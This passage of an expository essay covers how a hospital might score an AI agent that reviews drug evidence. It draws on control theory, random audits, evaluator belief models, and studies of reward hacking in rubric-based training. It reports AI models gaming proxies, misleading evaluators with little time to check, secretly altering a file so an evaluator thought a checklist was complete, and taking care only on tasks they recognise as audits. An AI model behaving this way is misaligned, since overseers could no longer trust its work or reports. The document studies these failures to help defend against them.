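| Private prisons | A fixed price or daily fee for specified services | Cheaper staff; longer stays under a daily fee | Restraint in using force; quality of guards | Accreditation and monitors on site |
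| Separate building contract | Construction only | The cheapest building that meets the contract | Later running costs and quality of service | One contract for building and operating |
| Utilities, old rules | Capital and running costs apart | Replacing equipment instead of repairing it | Lowest total cost | A single allowance with a fixed capitalisation rate |
| Utilities, single allowance | All spending within one price control | Saving money; doing cheap work first | Costs left for the next period | Allowances based on the assumed mix of work; protected maintenance budgets for water |
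| US job training | Employment on the day of exit | Well-timed exits | Long-run gains from training | Measuring jobs and earnings three months later |
| English health targets | A few waiting and response times | Speed within the limit | Follow-up care; waits before the clock starts | Audits and less predictable measurement |

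## Deciding what to do with outcomes that cannot be checked

Officials set the ambulance and job-training targets by starting with what they could count. A hospital that wants to score its review agent can instead start by listing every outcome it cares about, including those it doesn't know how to score, and only then consider how to check each one. If an outcome isn't on the list, the score will omit it without anyone having decided to leave it out.

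For each outcome, the hospital needs to know whether it can observe the result in time and whether it understands the steps that lead to a good result.

### Sorting the outcomes

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, uses these two questions to explain how organisations supervise their staff. The manager of a tin-can factory understands the production process completely. If the workers and machines do everything correctly, the manager knows the cans are good without looking at them. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write rules for picking dresses that will sell, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns.

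The Apollo moon programme could check both its steps and its outcome, because engineers could specify every step and everyone would know whether the crew had returned. Ouchi would normally choose the cheaper check, but a single failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers followed every step. A company's research laboratory can check neither, because no set of rules reliably produces discoveries and it may take 50 years for anyone to appreciate one fully.

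In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) sorts government agencies in a similar way, by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see what comes of it. In a production agency, such as a tax office, they can see both. In a procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime, they can see the work but not the result. Commanders can watch soldiers train but cannot find out whether they would win a war. In a craft agency, such as an army at war, they can see the result but not the work. Commanders know who holds a town but not what each soldier did. In a coping agency, such as a police force, they can see neither, because a police chief cannot watch officers on patrol or tell how much crime they prevented.

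Managers need to see the steps, according to Wilson, and to understand them, according to Ouchi. A review agent's log records every search it ran and every file it opened, so the agent's steps are easier to see than a patrol officer's. But a log of 400 searches is useful only to someone who knows what a good search looks like. The hospital should therefore treat steps as checkable only if it can see and judge them.

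| | Steps checkable | Steps not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| **Result observable in time** | Check either one (Apollo; production agency) | Check the result (boutique; craft agency) |
| **Result not observable in time** | Check the steps (tin-can factory; procedural agency) | Neither check works (research laboratory; coping agency) |

The six outcomes of the drug review fall into all four groups.

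| Outcome | Result observable in time? | Steps checkable? | Nearest type | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Yes | Yes | Production | Count the words |
| Truth of the claims | Yes, for a sample | Yes: open the study and find the figure | Production for the sample, procedural for the rest | Audit a sample |
| Coverage of the studies | Rarely | Yes: librarians have standard search methods | Procedural | Score the search |
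| Reviewers' time | Yes | No: it is hard to say what makes a draft slow to check | Craft | Log the hours |
| Weighing of the evidence | Rarely | Only in part | Coping | Combine several weak checks |
| Patients' later health | No | No | Coping | Leave the decision to people |

Evidence on bonuses suggests that these differences matter. Frey, Homberg and Osterloh (2013), in *Organizational Control Systems and Pay-for-Performance in the Public Service*, cite Safelite, a car-glass company where anyone could count the units each worker assembled. When the company introduced piecework pay, productivity rose by 36 percent while salary costs rose by 9 percent. Of the 36 points, 20 came from stronger incentives and 16 from changes in who chose to work there.

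Dutch police forces earned money for meeting numerical targets, such as the number of fines, and Frey and colleagues report doubts that this did much to reduce crime. They also cite a review of 57 studies of performance pay in the public sector, which concluded that such pay "persistently fails to deliver its promise". Measurement is one possible reason. Another is that public employees seem to care less about money and more about doing good than private employees do, so the same bonus might affect them differently.

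### Splitting an outcome into smaller ones

An outcome that seems uncheckable as a whole may have parts that are easier to check. In a later essay, *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) rejects city-wide crime rates as a measure of police work because police only partly affect them. He recommends choosing one problem in one neighbourhood, such as a bar with frequent fights, and comparing conditions before and after the police act. The police could track calls from that address, survey the neighbours by telephone, or pay a resident to count drug dealers and beggars on the street at set times.

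Critics object that the trouble may move to the next neighbourhood. Wilson replies that, on the available evidence, usually much less than all of it moves. Neighbourhood and citywide measures can also conflict, since life in a neighbourhood may improve while the city's crime rate rises.

The hospital could treat patients' health in the same way. If the review advises a lower dose for patients with weak kidneys, the hospital can check within weeks whether doctors prescribed that dose. This makes part of the outcome observable, although it doesn't show whether patients will have strokes in five years' time.

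Some of the work of weighing evidence can also be checked. A pharmacist can check whether the agent recorded how each trial assigned its patients and how many dropped out, but deciding how far those facts should reduce confidence in a trial still takes judgement.

### Scoring a proxy

A proxy gives training a quick, easily obtained signal where it would otherwise have none. An agent can raise a proxy without improving the outcome, as earlier examples showed, but some proxies are poor even when nobody tries to exploit them. Wilson points out that the share of a hospital's patients who recover may depend more on how well they look after themselves than on the hospital. A good inner-city school may send few students to Princeton but many to jobs at Lockheed, an aircraft maker, and nobody routinely records those jobs.

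Police forces often fall back on response times and arrests, which describe what the police do and may have no relation to how safe people are. Wilson also notes that government's heavy emphasis on such measures pushes private schools and hospitals to rely on them more than they otherwise would.

Before adopting a proxy, the hospital should therefore consider what else could change it and how the agent could most easily raise it. If the hospital used the reporting of known side effects as a proxy for patients' health, the agent could list every side effect ever recorded, and a doctor would struggle to find the dangerous ones.

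### Scoring the method

For coverage, the hospital can score the search itself. It might give points for using the main databases, checking the registers where researchers announce trials in advance, and recording a reason for each excluded study. It can do this on the day the agent finishes. Luck also matters less, because a thorough search earns the same score even if there is little to find.

Supervising every step can take a lot of labour. Ouchi studied a parts distributor whose purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with only 22 employees. They learned most of what they needed to know about price from manufacturers' competing bids, so they did not have to study how each factory worked. The warehouse, where foremen watched the staff at work, had about 1,400 employees, including 150 managers. A program that reads an agent's logs can make such supervision take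 much less labour.

Scoring the method fails when following the steps no longer leads to good results. An agent could query every database on the list with poorly chosen terms and still earn full marks. It also has no incentive to find a better method than the one the hospital wrote down. In work like that of Ouchi's research laboratory, nobody knows the right method, so rules about method would probably reward the wrong things.

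### Imposing a constraint

A constraint sets a limit that no success elsewhere can offset. If the hospital deducts 5 points when the agent leaves out a trial without saying so, the agent can make up the loss by earning 5 points for coverage. If the hospital instead scores the whole review zero, the agent cannot make up the loss elsewhere in the review.

Constraints work best on actions that leave a record. The hospital could reject any review that cites a study the agent never opened, because the log records which files it opened. "Do not harm patients" would be useless as a constraint, since nobody could tell from a review whether the agent had broken it.

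An agent can also follow a rule in form only, for example by opening each file and reading one line. If a rule is so strict that every attempt in a training group breaks it, all the attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from them.

### Weakening the incentive

In the multitask model, a weaker incentive for measured work can be best when other important work isn't measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. A developer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for letting other drivers merge so that traffic flows. They suggest that the developer may have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly so that even an unreliable reward for cooperation has some effect.

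A developer can weaken a reward's effect by training for fewer rounds, making smaller changes in each round, or penalising the system for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Halving every score changes nothing in the group formula, because the average and standard deviation halve too. If the score has several parts, reducing the weight of one part does work, because it reduces that part's share of the total. The developer can also cap the points for coverage, for example once the agent has found 95 percent of a known set of trials.

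This option gives up some real improvement on the measured task and relies on the system doing the unmeasured work well anyway. Ouchi's laboratory relies on its scientists in a similar way. It hires people whose long training has taught them to value good research, and it encourages rituals, such as seminars and publication, that remind them of those values. Ouchi calls this clan control and argues in *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans* (1980) that it is efficient when performance is hard to judge and people's goals differ little. When goals differ more, an organisation needs better measurement.

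The closest equivalent for an AI system is to choose a model that already weighs evidence well on test questions and then train it lightly. Frey and colleagues similarly recommend selecting and socialising public employees, giving awards, and using output measures to explore instead of to set pay. For example, a hospital could record coverage without rewarding it. But Ouchi warns that clans, which are weakly monitored, can drift far off course before anyone corrects them. The same could happen to a lightly supervised model that developers keep updating for other purposes.

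### Giving the task to a separate system

The hospital could use one agent to search and another to weigh the evidence. Strongly rewarding the search agent for coverage would then take no effort away from weighing. Dividing the work this way among employees would mean hiring and managing more people, but with AI systems it mostly means paying for a second round of training.

The two agents need separate training as well as separate instructions. If one model learns from both rewards, habits it picks up while searching can carry over to its weighing. Separating the agents doesn't make weighing measurable, so the hospital still needs another option from this section for the second agent. As with separate prison contracts, the first agent also gains nothing by helping the second.

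### Auditing a random sample

Some outcomes take too much work to check every time but can be checked occasionally. A pharmacist might need a day to compare every claim in a review with its source. The hospital does not have the staff time to do that for each of the thousands of reviews in a training run, but it could do it for one in twenty.

Suppose neglecting the sources gains the agent g points elsewhere in the score. The hospital audits each review with probability p and takes away L points if it finds neglect. Neglect does not pay if

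p × L ≥ g

If neglect gains 2 points and the hospital audits 5 percent of reviews, the penalty has to be at least 40 points to offset the gain. Training makes a behaviour less common if it scores worse on average, whether or not the agent does this calculation.

The hospital should select reviews at random after the agent has finished, so that nothing in the task reveals whether it will be audited. The hospital can impose a 40-point penalty on a machine at no cost, whereas a pharmacist could not pay a fine forty times the usual amount. But large, rare penalties make the signal noisy. For an agent that always neglects the sources, the penalty has a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, more than four times the 2 points at stake.

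Auditors also make mistakes. If an audit catches neglect with probability d and wrongly reports it with probability f, the expected penalty for careless work exceeds that for careful work by p × (d − f) × L, and this difference must be at least g. If d is 60 percent and f is 10 percent, the penalty in the example has to rise from 40 points to 80. A careful agent would then lose an average of 0.4 points per review to false reports.

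The hospital can estimate the score each review would have received if someone had checked it, instead of punishing neglect. Suppose a review passes (1) or fails (0), and half of all reviews pass. The hospital audits 5 percent, multiplies each audited result by 20, and gives every unaudited review 0. The average score is 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5, which is the true average. But the variance is 0.025 × 400 − 0.25 = 9.75, which is 39 times the variance of 0.25 that the hospital would have gotten by auditing every review.

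The hospital can reduce this by starting from a guess for every review and using the audits to correct it. Each review's score is its guess, and if the review is audited, the hospital adds 20 times the guess's error (the audited result minus the guess). If e is the average squared error of the guesses, the variance is 0.25 + 19e.

| Guess for each review | Average squared error | Variance | Compared with auditing everything |
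|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 9.75 | 39 times |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.00 | 20 times |
| An automatic check that is right 90 percent of the time | 0.10 | 2.15 | 8.6 times |

An automatic check and an audit can be more useful together than either is alone. As long as the audits are random and accurate, the signal stays correct on average even if the agent learns to fool the check. The signal does become noisier in that case, because the check's guesses get worse.

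If the hospital only wants to evaluate the agent, it can ignore the unaudited reviews and average the audited results. A hundred audits give a standard error of 5 percentage points. The hospital would need 3,900 reviews, about 195 of them audited, to reach the same precision by multiplying the audited results by 20 and scoring the rest as 0. The multiplication is useful mainly in training, where each attempt needs its own score.

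The group formula also interferes with the weighting of audited passes because it divides by the standard deviation. A group with one audited pass and seven zeros gives the same result whether that pass counts as 20 or 1. About two-thirds of groups of eight contain no audit. A developer who wants the average to stay correct must leave out the division.

Neither calculation helps if the auditor cannot discover the truth. Suppose a pharmacist can do no better than chance at judging, from the review alone, whether the new drug will cause more bleeding over five years. The pharmacist reports harm equally often for good and bad reviews, so d equals f and no penalty can separate the good reviews from the bad. Multiplying the pharmacist's answers by 20 gives a correct average of the pharmacist's opinions, not of the patients' health, and more audits make that average more precise but no more accurate.

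### Waiting for the result

The hospital could wait and score the agent on what happened to patients. Results that arrive later are hard to fake, and they may reveal harms that nobody thought to put in the rubric. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly suggest that the developer of a system that labels photographs on a social network could also reward it for the network's growth, advertising income and lack of bad publicity. They note that when Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, the error probably hurt the company on all these measures, although the designers had not foreseen it. The economic equivalent is to sell a firm to its manager, who then bears all the consequences of running it.

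Many other things affect such results. Suppose the old blood thinner leaves patients with a 2 percent risk of stroke each year and the new one lowers it to 1.8 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 73,000 patients on each drug for a year. One hospital will never have that many patients, and the study would produce only one score for one review.

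By then, the developer would also have replaced the agent. Ouchi hesitates to reward scientists for results for the same reason. A laboratory that waited decades to judge a discovery could not use that judgement to manage the scientist who made it. Late results are more useful for correcting what a signal covers than for training an agent. If patients have more stomach bleeds than expected, the hospital can add that risk to the next version of the rubric.

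### Training on stand-in tasks

A stand-in task resembles the real one but has a known answer. The hospital could give the agent a question that a large trial settled in 2020, let it read only studies from before 2018, and compare its conclusion with the trial's. It could also plant a false figure in a set of studies and see whether the agent notices. Shi and colleagues used stand-ins when they added unanswerable mathematics problems to training.

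Stand-ins that the hospital mixes with real work also serve as audits, at no extra cost. If one task in twenty is a stand-in and the agent cannot tell which, the calculation for a 5 percent audit applies. If the agent can tell, it can take care only on the stand-ins, and they no longer deter carelessness on the real work.

Designers can try to remove the clues. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related technique from 2015, in which researchers hid from a learning program whether each example came from the training setting or a new one. The program then classified examples from the new setting better than standard networks did.

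A language model may recall the answer to an old medical question instead of weighing the evidence, because it may have read about the 2020 trial during its first stage of training. Questions that trials settled after that stage avoid this problem, but there are few of them. Settled questions may also be easier than open ones, because researchers found a way to answer them.

### Asking for an overall judgement

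Experienced supervisors can often recognize good work without being able to list the reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from the economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in which a garage paid mechanics for each completed repair. The mechanics misled customers about which repairs their cars needed, because the garage could count repairs but not honest diagnoses. A manager's overall opinion of a mechanic could have taken honesty into account.

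Baker, Gibbons and Murphy studied bonuses that depend on such opinions. Courts can't enforce these bonuses, so an employer may refuse to pay, and workers will trust the promise only if the employer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A hospital isn't tempted to withhold a high score from a review agent, because it pays nothing to give one.

The hospital could ask a specialist in trial methods to mark each review out of ten for how well it weighs the evidence. The specialist can penalise a fault that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as treating two reports of the same trial as independent evidence. But the mark reflects only what the specialist notices, and fluent writing can hide many faults. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites experiments by Wen and others in which language models misled people who had little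 time or skill to check the models' answers and programs. These people overestimated how well the models had done.

Ouchi warns that a control system with unreliable measures is likely to "systematically reward a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". An overall mark from a hurried reader is an unreliable measure. The hospital can test it by planting errors in some reviews and seeing whether the specialist's marks fall.

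### Helping the evaluator

AI systems can help a human evaluator check more. They might find the page that supports each claim, or point out the weakest parts of a review. In debate, two systems argue for opposite conclusions before a human judge, and each tries to expose errors in the other's case. This method assumes that settling one disputed point is easier than redoing the whole analysis.

Suppose a review contains 60 claims, one of them false, and a pharmacist has time to check three. If the pharmacist picks the three at random, they will find the false claim 5 percent of the time. If an opposing system picks them instead, and includes the false one 70 percent of the time, the penalty needed to deter a gain of 2 points falls from 40 points to about 3 by the audit formula.

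This works only if the pharmacist can settle a point once someone has raised it. The pharmacist can settle a dispute over a wrong figure by checking the source. But if the systems disagree about whether missing patients biased a trial, the pharmacist may side with the more persuasive one. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same errors. And if the hospital trains the assistant on the pharmacist's approval, the assistant too has an incentive to please the pharmacist.

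The evaluator's evidence also has to come from a source the agent cannot alter. Lang and Forré cite work by Denison and others in which a language model changed a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so the evaluator believed a checklist was complete. The hospital should therefore take its logs from the database server, not from the agent's account of its searches.

### Learning from an evaluator who misses things

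Even mistaken feedback can be informative if the developer knows what the evaluator believed. In the robot-claw experiment, people approved of a claw that only appeared to hold an object. A developer who knew that they believed the claw was holding the object could have inferred that they valued holding, and rewarded actual holding instead.

Lang and Forré turn this idea into a theory of human belief models. They assume that a person values a piece of work by its features, each of which has a weight. The work's true value is the sum of the weights of the features it has, and the person's mark is the same sum for the features they believe it has. The developer knows the marks and both sets of features, and wants to find the weights.

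One of their examples concerns a person who marks computer code and overlooks a security flaw. Suppose the person gives these marks:

| Program | Features it has | Features the person notices | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, simple | Works, simple | 4 |
| B | Works, security flaw | Works | 3 |
| C | Works, security flaw | Works, security flaw | −2 |

The developer can tell from A and B alone that working code is worth 3 points and simplicity 1, but not how to weight security flaws, because the person did not notice the one in B. A weight of −5 would fit the marks, but so would +5, which would reward flaws. Program C shows that the weight is −5, because the person noticed its flaw and gave it 5 points less than working code alone would get. The developer can now correct the mark for B from 3 to −2, even though the person still believes B is safe.

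In general, the feedback leaves the true values ambiguous by the set

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Here V is the set of weights that the developer considers possible, E turns weights into marks, and Λ turns weights into true values. Ker E contains all the changes in the weights that would leave every mark the same. The ambiguity consists of all the differences in true value that cannot be detected from the marks. Lang and Forré prove that it disappears if the features of every possible piece of work are a linear combination of the sets of features that the person has believed in. So the person can miss a fault in some cases as long as they notice it in others.

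Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. In another example, a child rates stories that vary in rule-breaking, scariness, moral lessons and how much the plot jumps in time. Four well-chosen stories are enough to work out how much weight the child gives each feature. Three are enough if the developer already knows that the child's weight for scariness is exactly the opposite of the weight for moral lessons.

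For the drug review, this means the hospital should include reviews in which each serious fault is easy to see. If pharmacists have marked down an obvious case of biased dropouts, the hospital can apply the same penalty to hidden cases. But it must find those cases by some other means, because the theory assumes that the developer knows the true features of every review. For patients' health, the hospital already knows that bleeding is bad, but it doesn't know which reviews will lead to bleeding, and a belief model cannot provide that information.

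Lang and Forré hope that a very capable language model's internal representations could replace an explicit list of features. A second version of the model would imitate what the human notices, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical evaluator or because it comes from an earlier, less capable stage of training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they did not test it experimentally. The guarantee also weakens if people only compare pieces of work instead of scoring each one, and developers usually collect human feedback as comparisons.

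A simpler version applies when the evaluator could understand the whole record but has seen only part of it. The developer trains a model to predict the evaluator's marks from exactly what the evaluator saw, then uses it to score the complete record. If a pharmacist read only the finished review, the developer should train the model on that review rather than the agent's full log, because the log could teach the model to associate a shortcut the pharmacist never saw with good marks.

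### Choosing what to do

These options give the hospital five possible decisions about an outcome. The hospital can include the outcome in the score, replace it with something else, constrain the agent, weaken the incentives that compete with the outcome, or withhold the task from the agent.

| Decision | When it fits | In the drug review | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include | Someone can establish the result, at least for a random sample | Audit claims; count words; log pharmacists' hours | The agent recognises audits; too few audits leave the signal noisy |
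| Substitute | The result is out of reach, but a known method, a smaller outcome or a stand-in task tracks it | Score the search; use questions that later trials settled | The agent follows the method without doing the work; skill on stand-ins does not carry over |
| Constrain | A breach leaves a record, and no gain elsewhere would excuse it | Reject reviews that cite unopened studies | The agent complies in form only |
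| Weaken | Scored work takes effort from important work that nobody can check well | Cap the points for coverage to protect weighing | The hospital loses real improvements; the agent's good habits fade |
| Withhold | A mistake would do serious harm, and neither the result nor the steps are checkable | Let the committee judge what the evidence means for patients | People approve the agent's work without examining it |

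An outcome can need more than one of these approaches. To assess how well a review weighs the evidence, the hospital might cap the points for coverage, use stand-in questions, and have a specialist mark a few reviews closely. If these checks disagree, the hospital should investigate before training further.

The hospital should be most willing to withhold a task when it could not undo a mistake. Economists give a related reason for keeping some decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that when a contract cannot cover everything, control of an asset should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect its value. In the drug review, the decision that matters most is how much extra bleeding to accept in return for fewer strokes, and no rubric can specify that in advance for every drug.

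Leaving that decision to the committee does not guarantee that the committee will really make it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to put one's choice into effect. A committee that knows only what it reads in the agent's review has formal authority but little real authority. Its members could regain some by reading the two or three most important trials themselves before they open the review.

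## Writing the quality criteria

Once the hospital has chosen which outcomes to score, it needs criteria that a judge can apply to every review. The judge is usually another language model, because people could not mark enough responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 12,519 medical questions, with 16 responses per question and five passes through the set, or about a million responses to mark.

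### How a rubric becomes a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt has its own rubric. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge reads the prompt, the response and the criteria, and gives each criterion a mark g, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The reward is

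R = [sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of all |w|

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the committee asks whether the new blood thinner causes more bleeding than the current one in patients with weak kidneys, and the agent gives this short answer:

"Major bleeding occurred in 2.1 percent of trial patients on the new drug and 3.0 percent on the current one. Patients with weak kidneys should take the lower dose. The new drug is safe at every stage of kidney disease."

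The trial had in fact excluded patients with severe kidney disease.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the rate of major bleeding on each drug | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says that the trial excluded patients with severe kidney disease | 4 | No | 0 |
| Recommends the lower dose for patients with weak kidneys | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests consulting a kidney specialist | 1 | No | 0 |
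| Claims that the drug is safe for patients the trial excluded | −3 | Yes | 0 |

The answer earns 8 of 16 possible points, so R is 0.5. If the agent's other three attempts score 0.25, 0.25 and 0, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. The group formula then assigns this answer a value of about +1.41, so training makes the answer more likely, including its false claim about safety.

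A blank page would score 3/16 because it makes no false claim. Some developers instead subtract the penalties and divide by the positive weights alone. This answer would then score 5/13 and a blank page 0. Both scoring methods lead to the same training update, unless the developer raises negative totals to zero.

### When the judge misapplies the criteria

A rubric score can rise when quality has not improved, either because the judge credits criteria that the response does not meet or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their experiment to separate these causes.

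For both medical and science questions, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). As a reference, they used a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

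Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of weight that the panel unanimously rejected among criteria the training judge had started to credit. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. In two larger models trained with the weak medical judge, it also rose by about 25 percentage points.

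Results were similar on a separate test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36 percent of cases, the judge gave full credit when the response met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, it credited something the response had only implied, and in 29 percent it accepted a related but different point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with almost the same proportions of each type.

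A rubric writer can prevent some of these mistakes. A judge given the criterion "Gives the bleeding rate on each drug and explains how certain it is" may check only for the rate, so the hospital should split it into two criteria.

The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's instructions, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and calculated how much less probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising until about the end. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it cannot reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

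### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by having the panel compare the original and trained models' answers with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it. The panel also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

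| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. All three panel members rated them as more complete but worse overall. In both fields, using the strong judge instead of the weak one more than halved the fall in overall quality. But even in science, where the fall was smallest, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons made without a rubric.

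The researchers then classified 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Presence criteria, which are met when a response contains something specified, made up 90.2 percent of the total weight. Absence criteria, which are met when a response avoids errors or other unwanted content, made up 8.6 percent, and the rest fit neither class. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which went from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, but the panel's safety rating did not improve.

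The reference judges behind these results are themselves models, so they may share blind spots with the training judges, even though they agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Each set-up had only one training run, so chance could have affected the numbers. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also correlational, because the researchers did not train on rebalanced rubrics to see whether quality recovered.

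The comparison without a rubric could also penalize length. Under its instructions, the panel had to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and the correctness scale was based on the number of false claims rather than their share. When the model satisfied more presence criteria on a given question, its answer tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. Much of the fall in correctness may therefore come from length, though a pharmacist would still have more errors to find.

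### Why content is easier to list than faults

Someone who knows the evidence on blood thinners can list most of what a good review should contain, including the main trials, the rates of stroke and bleeding, and the right dose for patients with weak kidneys, but nobody can list every way a review can go wrong. It might apply a correct rate to the wrong group of patients, treat a small trial as decisive, or put its recommendation after ten pages of background.

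The way people write rubrics adds to the imbalance. Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from RubricHub, which they say generates criteria from reference answers. A good reference answer shows what to include, but not the mistakes its writer avoided. It is also easier to judge whether a review includes something, since the judge only has to find one passage. To decide that a review contains no false statements, the judge has to check every statement.

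Presence criteria can become far too specific. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. The rubric calls for a brief, direct answer, but it also requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", two names for the injury at least twice each, and a section titled "Upper Age Limit".

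### Adding criteria for known faults

One remedy is to write more negative criteria, but they take work to write and cover only the faults that someone has thought of. As with any deduction in a weighted sum, the agent can also earn back the lost points elsewhere. Yang and colleagues cite work by He and others, who added a fixed set of negative criteria to every rubric to penalise known faults. They did so after seeing models write long evaluations of their own answers, apparently to fool the judge.

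Developers can also revise the rubric during training, because a fault may appear only once the model has learned to exploit the existing criteria. A method by Rezaei and others draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of responses. If reviews become padded halfway through a run, the developer can start to penalise padding. Someone or something still has to notice the padding, and scores from before and after a revision are no longer comparable. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing both remedies but did not do so.

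### Using a fixed check where possible

Another approach is to reduce the number of criteria that depend on a model's judgement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number or a time, a language model copies the value from the response and a fixed program compares it with the known answer. For other criteria, the same model judges the response and awards no, half or full credit.

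The model that copies the value never receives the known answer, so it cannot supply a value that the response lacks. For the same reason, it does not receive the image when it copies values or judges responses.

Yu and colleagues also divide criteria into essential and additional ones. A response scores 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. If the hospital made it essential to mention the excluded patients, the answer in the example would score 0 instead of 0.5.

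Yu and colleagues compared their method, RLR³, with training that rewarded only the final answer. The original model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. With three sets of training questions, answer-only rewards raised this average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, while RLR³ raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The researchers chose the best version from each run using the same benchmarks, which probably inflates both methods' scores.

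A separate audit measured the fixed program's effect more directly. The researchers wrote 1,000 faulty responses and counted how often the scoring system wrongly gave them credit. The program reduced this rate from 15.1 to 11.5 percent for responses that never gave a final answer, and from 21.2 to 18.0 percent for responses designed to deceive the judge. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95 percent with or without the program.

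In a drug review, a program could check bleeding rates, doses and the number of patients in a trial, but not whether the review weighs the evidence well. Whether a program can check a criterion should therefore determine how the hospital marks it, not how much weight it gets. Otherwise the hospital would again be rewarding mainly what is easy to measure.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random subset of its criteria at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is left out. The remaining criteria are the same for all responses to a prompt, so their scores are still comparable.

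Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 6 points. One gains all 6 on a single criterion, and the other gains 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both responses lead by 3 points on average. The standard deviation of the lead is 3 for the first response but only about 1.2 for the second, so the response that is better on many criteria gives a steadier training signal. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

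They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the medical score the stronger judge gave the largest model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 percent. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

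| Model size and field | No dropout | About 30% of criteria dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Most of these figures come from single runs. The 4-billion medical model with 50 percent dropout had a late average of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. The second figure is no better than the result without dropout, so the smaller gains in the table could be due to chance.

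Dropout also slows the decline more than it raises the peak. In science, the largest model's best score was 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped. Stopping training at the peak would have helped far more than dropout did, but a developer needs an independent check to recognise the peak.

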